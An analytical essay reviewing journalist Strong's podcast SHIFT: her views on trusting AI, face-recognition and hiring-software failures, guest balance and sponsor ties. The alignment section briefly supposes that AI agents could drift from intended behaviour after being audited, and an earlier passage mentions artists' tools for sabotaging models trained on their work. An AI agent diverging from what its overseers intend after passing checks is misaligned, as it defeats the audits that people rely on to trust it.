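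Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, before the settlement, when she was eight months pregnant. Again, a search had falsely matched her and a witness, this time the victim, had picked her from a line-up. Detroit's earlier restriction did not protect her because carjacking is a violent crime.

In the United States, the rules on police use still come mainly from states, cities and courts. Washington State requires its agencies to tell criminal defendants before trial if they used face recognition. A Maryland law passed in 2024 lets police use it only for serious crimes and requires evidence independent of the match. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to details of the software that had identified him, including its error rates. These measures give defendants much of what Williams got by accident. They do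 less for people the police question and release, and nothing for shoppers a store has put on a list.

Britain has gone further with live face recognition, which Biometric Update's *BU podcast talks police use of live facial recognition* calls particularly controversial. In April 2026, Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reported that police forces across Britain were introducing face recognition without clear limits on its use. The journalist Mark Wilding told the magazine about evidence of racial bias in the technology and about a young man whom police had arrested for a crime he didn't commit.

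## What does she say about trusting AI, and does her later work follow it?

In two 2024 interviews, with MIT Sloan Management Review in February and Big Valley Marketing in August, Strong explained how she decides whether to trust AI. She advised checking whether it works, using it carefully, fixing what goes wrong, and not leaving the decisions to a few people. SHIFT has released more than a hundred episodes since then, which gives plenty of material for comparing her later work with this advice.

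### Seeing it work

Strong told MIT Sloan Management Review that knowing a product could work in theory doesn't persuade her. "I trust that it works because somebody shows me it works", she said. She was thinking of the researchers who wrongly ruled out face recognition on masked faces. Because she didn't know the several reasons they had for thinking it shouldn't work, she found it easier to accept that it did. She accepted the label "cynic" but said she was a curious one and not mean about it.

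This attitude got her into the fighter plane in 2023. Red 6 was trying to use its augmented-reality display to solve a problem in pilot training. According to Strong, training accidents had long killed more American fighter pilots than anything else. Pilots go from a simulator to a real plane, and then have to learn to refuel in the air and land on an aircraft carrier. They rarely get to practise against a Chinese jet, so they fly against each other and pretend the other plane is a different model with a differently trained pilot.

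Strong doubted the display, partly because her own virtual-reality headsets stopped working when she left her living room. She took a flight to see it for herself and vomited while recording. She told the interviewers why she went and how sick she got, but not how well she could see the virtual jets.

Even a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often a system fails, or for whom. If interview software misjudges one applicant in 20, it has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes in a demonstration with ten applicants. If it misjudges only people with a particular accent, a demonstration that includes none of them will show no mistakes.

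Strong's rule is also much better if the person who needs convincing designs the test. The German-language test was more informative than a sales demonstration because Schellmann picked an input that the makers hadn't planned for. She described other tests of this kind at an event for business leaders, according to Bospar's *The Drawing Room* (2025). She had uploaded the same résumé as a PDF and as a Word document and got different personality scores. She had also got a high score by writing "I love teamwork" 50,000 times. She advised running such experiments yourself instead of leaving them to the vendor.

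Strong was surprised in a different way when a Boston Dynamics robot disobeyed her, and she spent several days thinking about it. She said that people will sometimes ask a robot to do something unsafe, and that a robot that helps an elderly person mustn't hurt them. She seems to mean that a trustworthy robot would have to refuse some orders. If so, watching a robot do everything it's told is a poor test of its safety.

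### Hammers and seat belts

When Big Valley Marketing asked whether people should trust AI, Strong asked in return whether they should trust a hammer. She called AI a tool that people can use "with caution and accountability" or use to make a mess. The comparison is useful because it keeps people responsible for how they use the tool, so an employer who turns down a good applicant can't blame the computer.

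But a carpenter chooses the hammer and is usually the one hurt by a mistake. In hiring, the employer uses the software, but its results affect the applicant. Robert Williams couldn't have avoided arrest by using face recognition more carefully, because he wasn't the one using it.

The comparison also puts too little responsibility on the maker. An employer couldn't see what the English score measured as easily as anyone can see what a hammer does. The German-language test, from Strong's own programme, is the best evidence against what she said in 2024. Bospar reports that Schellmann told the business leaders to demand contracts under which vendors share the liability. Her advice makes sense only if the tool may be at fault.

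SHIFT has since moved away from comparing AI to a hammer. Several episodes deal with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. In the notes for an August 2025 episode on legal software, Strong wrote that delegating work to agents starts to feel "less like a tool and more like real collaboration". In her notes for a March 2026 episode, she wrote that agents challenge the assumption, built into companies' security, that humans make the decisions. Responsibility is harder to assign when the employer, the maker and the agent's own choice of steps all affect what happens.

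Strong also compared AI with driving, saying that people had to drive before they knew they needed seat belts. She expects the same sort of correction with AI, and she doesn't think a fault necessarily makes somebody a bad actor. This view is fair. It's also useful, because a company has more reason to hide a mistake if it expects everyone to treat it as malice. Her view rests on an optimism she credits to another journalist, who told her that reporters do the job because they believe people can fix a problem once they understand it.

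Seat belts needed laws as well as understanding, though. The United States required carmakers to fit them from 1968, and in 1984 New York became the first state to require drivers to wear them. A company can also owe someone a remedy without having acted in bad faith, just as a carmaker must recall a car with faulty brakes even if the fault was unintentional.

Strong's comparison with cars leaves out how obvious crashes were. Rejected applicants often can't tell that software judged them, so the bad experiences that would lead to a correction don't accumulate. That is a good reason for laws that require telling applicants when software is used to judge them.

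### Claims about the future

Strong told Big Valley Marketing that people can say whatever they want about the future because it hasn't happened yet. She would rather look at how people use AI now. She had told MIT Sloan Management Review much the same, agreeing with one of its hosts, Sam Ransbotham, that the boring parts of AI deserve attention. She once wrote an article for the Journal arguing that AI needed to become boring before more business leaders would embrace it.

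This is a good rule for reporting on automated decisions. A rejected applicant can't check a vendor's claim that its software will soon be fair, but a reporter can check this year's scores. The rule is too strict for all reporting on AI, because some present decisions, such as which law to pass, depend on what people expect AI to do in five years. A reporter can ask a forecaster what evidence would change their mind, write down the answer and return to it later.

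In August 2024 Strong said she had spent enough time with AI to know the ways it was "still pretty stupid", and that she didn't think it would suddenly replace everyone. Her example was radiology, which people had once warned students not to study because AI would take the jobs. Instead the world ran short of radiologists, even though, in her view, AI turned out to be great at reading scans. She added that AI might not always need the human.

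By late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Her first remark therefore describes much weaker AI. Her more careful prediction, that AI wouldn't suddenly replace everyone, has held up better.

### The Race to Superintelligence

Her largest project since 2023 was about the kind of claim that she says nobody can check. In *The Race to Superintelligence*, Strong (2024) asked what superintelligence is and what the race to build it means in practice. Her Pulitzer Center fellowship funded the hour-long program, which SHIFT aired in three parts in October 2024 and repeated between May and July 2025.

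According to the Pulitzer Center, people often use "superintelligence" to mean a future AI that can do anything the human brain can do. (Many researchers would call that artificial general intelligence and reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people.) Company executives predicted it would arrive in anywhere from a few years to a few decades. The opening part explains how AI reached this point. The middle part covers threats "perceived and real", from human extinction to the loss of trust, privacy and consent. The last part covers the ethics of the systems people already use.

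So most of the documentary was about things a reporter can check. The guest thanked in the credits, Cade Metz of The New York Times, is a reporter and had no AI product to sell. The project also fits Strong's view that everybody should have a say, since it's hard to join an argument without knowing what its main word means. However, it explained more than it investigated, and the publicity promised listeners AI's "groundbreaking, mystifying, and world-changing potential", language that one of the competing AI companies could have used. By the end of May 2026, SHIFT had not carried either of the other hour-long programs she had in mind, on hiring and face recognition.

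### Who gets to speak on SHIFT

Strong told Big Valley Marketing that "we should all be at the table" and that a couple of people shouldn't decide everyone else's future. Her own forum for that discussion is SHIFT, which had 143 episodes by mid-May 2026, totaling about 50 hours, with a median length of 18 minutes.

SHIFT released 74 episodes from January 2025 to May 2026. Ten of them repeated others from the same period and three were the documentary, which leaves 61. Going by the show notes, all the guests in 45 of these were executives, founders, investors or other company staff, nearly always talking about their own business. Seven episodes had critics, campaigners or reporters who had investigated a company or a technology. The other nine had academics, former officials, or journalists explaining the news. Some episodes could be classified differently. For example, the seven include one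 with Frank McCourt, a businessman who wrote a book about reclaiming liberty and dignity on the internet.

In 2024, by contrast, company guests filled only about a third of the programmes from late May to mid-December. Strong interviewed the head of a group that helps whistleblowers, and a computer scientist whose tools let artists sabotage AI models trained on their work without permission. Khari Johnson, a reporter at CalMatters, discussed teachers who use AI to grade papers, which automates a decision about a child. Company guests can also discuss the people a decision harms. Holden Karau, a founder, described building software to help patients appeal when an insurer refuses to cover their treatment.

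Executives can also face hard questions, and the show notes don't record how hard Strong pressed them. Some of the company episodes follow her rule about seeing things work. She flew a drone with the people behind an imaging network, went to see space robots in New York and toured a factory that makes salmon without fish. But an 18-minute programme with one company leaves little time to check its claims.

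None of the guests in the 61 episodes appears to have been invited because software had judged them. *In Machines We Trust*, by contrast, had begun with Williams, whom software had judged. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, probably came closest, but Strong interviewed her about children and social media. Schellmann's appearance in January 2026 returned to the subject of rejected applicants, but the episode didn't feature one.

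In a November 2025 episode about trust, Strong discussed a poll by Edelman, the world's largest public relations firm, with Margot Edelman, who leads its technology practice. The title, "Without Trust, Innovation Stalls", treats distrust as an obstacle, even though an applicant is right to distrust software that can't tell German from English.

The later episodes are similarly mixed. By 4 November 2026 the show had reached 169 episodes. In October Strong spoke to the chief technology officer of the dairy company Land O'Lakes, to two music executives about who owns songs made with AI, and to DZ Kalman, a Harvard fellow who thinks about what religious traditions can add to debates over machine consciousness.

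She then repeated, for the second time, an interview with Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who wants Americans to vote by phone. Tusk argues that people already bank and file taxes on their phones, and that fraud in voting would be no harder to prevent. That is the sort of claim about the future she warned about. A bank can trace a disputed payment to the customer, but no one should be able to trace a secret ballot to the voter. The show notes call American voting "needlessly hard" in Strong's own voice and list no guest who disagrees with Tusk.

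### Alignment, agents and nightmares

SHIFT has done better with the alignment problem, the question of whether AI does what people intend. In February 2025 and again that August, it ran an interview with Brian Christian, an Oxford researcher who wrote the book *The Alignment Problem*. Strong introduced the problem by noting that what people say they want isn't always what they mean, whether they write code or give a machine examples to learn from.

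The hiring program that favoured lacrosse players had this fault. It correctly applied the patterns in past records, but those patterns weren't what the employer meant it to look for. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the program would look excellent in a demonstration that used similar records.

In March 2026 Strong asked Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, what it would mean if AI agents turned Marxist. The question is serious because developers have found ways for agents to retain what they learn on a job, so an agent's experience could change its later work in ways nobody predicted. That would make any earlier check less reliable. An auditor who tested an agent in January might know little about how it behaves in June, and a reporter who had watched it work would know even less.

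In *AI Ethics Needs a Nightmare, Not a North Star*, Strong (2026) asked whether the usual approach to responsible AI, which starts from values such as fairness and transparency, is "fundamentally broken" now that companies use agents. Her guest was Reid Blackman, who runs an AI ethics consultancy and had a new book out. Blackman tells companies to forget about values and name the disasters they most want to avoid. According to Bospar's account of a talk he gave in 2025, he says companies should then work out what resources they need to prevent those disasters and how to train people to use them.

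This is good advice for anyone who has to run an audit, because "be fair" is hard to test, whereas "don't mark down disabled applicants for clicking slowly" is fairly easy. The weakness is that the company writes the list, so it will certainly include an expensive lawsuit but might leave out a mistake that costs the company nothing because the victim never finds out.

### Stages and sponsors

Blackman gave that talk at The Drawing Room, a gathering in New York that Strong co-hosted with the journalist Jeff Wilser. About a third of the 61 SHIFT episodes came from conferences, salons or other events, which raises the question of how independent those episodes are. Organisers choose the speakers and often the topic. For example, HumanX, a technology conference, advertised a 2026 session in which two chief executives would "show how observability and real-time response help builders spot issues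 sooner". Their companies sell tools for doing that. SHIFT ran an episode with the same title and the same two guests in April.

Strong has a rule against taking a fee to host someone and then putting them on the air. She told Big Valley Marketing that she uses a recording from an event only if it was journalism. The rule deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't cover a host's own events or the other podcasts she presents.

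The Drawing Room sells tickets to about 100 executives, founders and researchers, who have to apply. The speakers in 2025 included people from Recursion, Altana and Icarus Robotics, and SHIFT featured all three companies that year. A later edition in Davos became a SHIFT episode with the chief executives of Cerebras and IonQ, and the episode notes included thanks to the event's three sponsors by name. The notes for Blackman's episode had links to his book and to a coming Drawing Room event where he and Strong would both speak. There's no sign that anyone paid to be on SHIFT. Still, a listener can't easily tell whether a guest is there because of the story or because of the Drawing Room, and Strong has an interest in staying on good terms with people who might speak at the next event.

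Strong also hosts podcasts that other organisations fund. Foreign Policy's *Strength in Numbers* is a show from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, and one of its aims is to help the United States stay competitive. Enterprise Ireland, a government agency that supports Irish companies, sponsors Situation Room Studios' *The Next Innovation*. In the episode *Irish Minister on Ireland's Booming Tech Hub*, Strong interviewed a minister and the agency's chief executive.

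In January 2026 SHIFT carried an episode of The Next Innovation in which Strong discussed the year's technology trends with three journalists, including Wilser. The sponsor wasn't a guest, so this didn't break her rule. But in her notes for SHIFT listeners, Strong named the producers without mentioning Enterprise Ireland, and described Wilser's books and articles without mentioning the salon. Two more sentences would have disclosed both to the audience.
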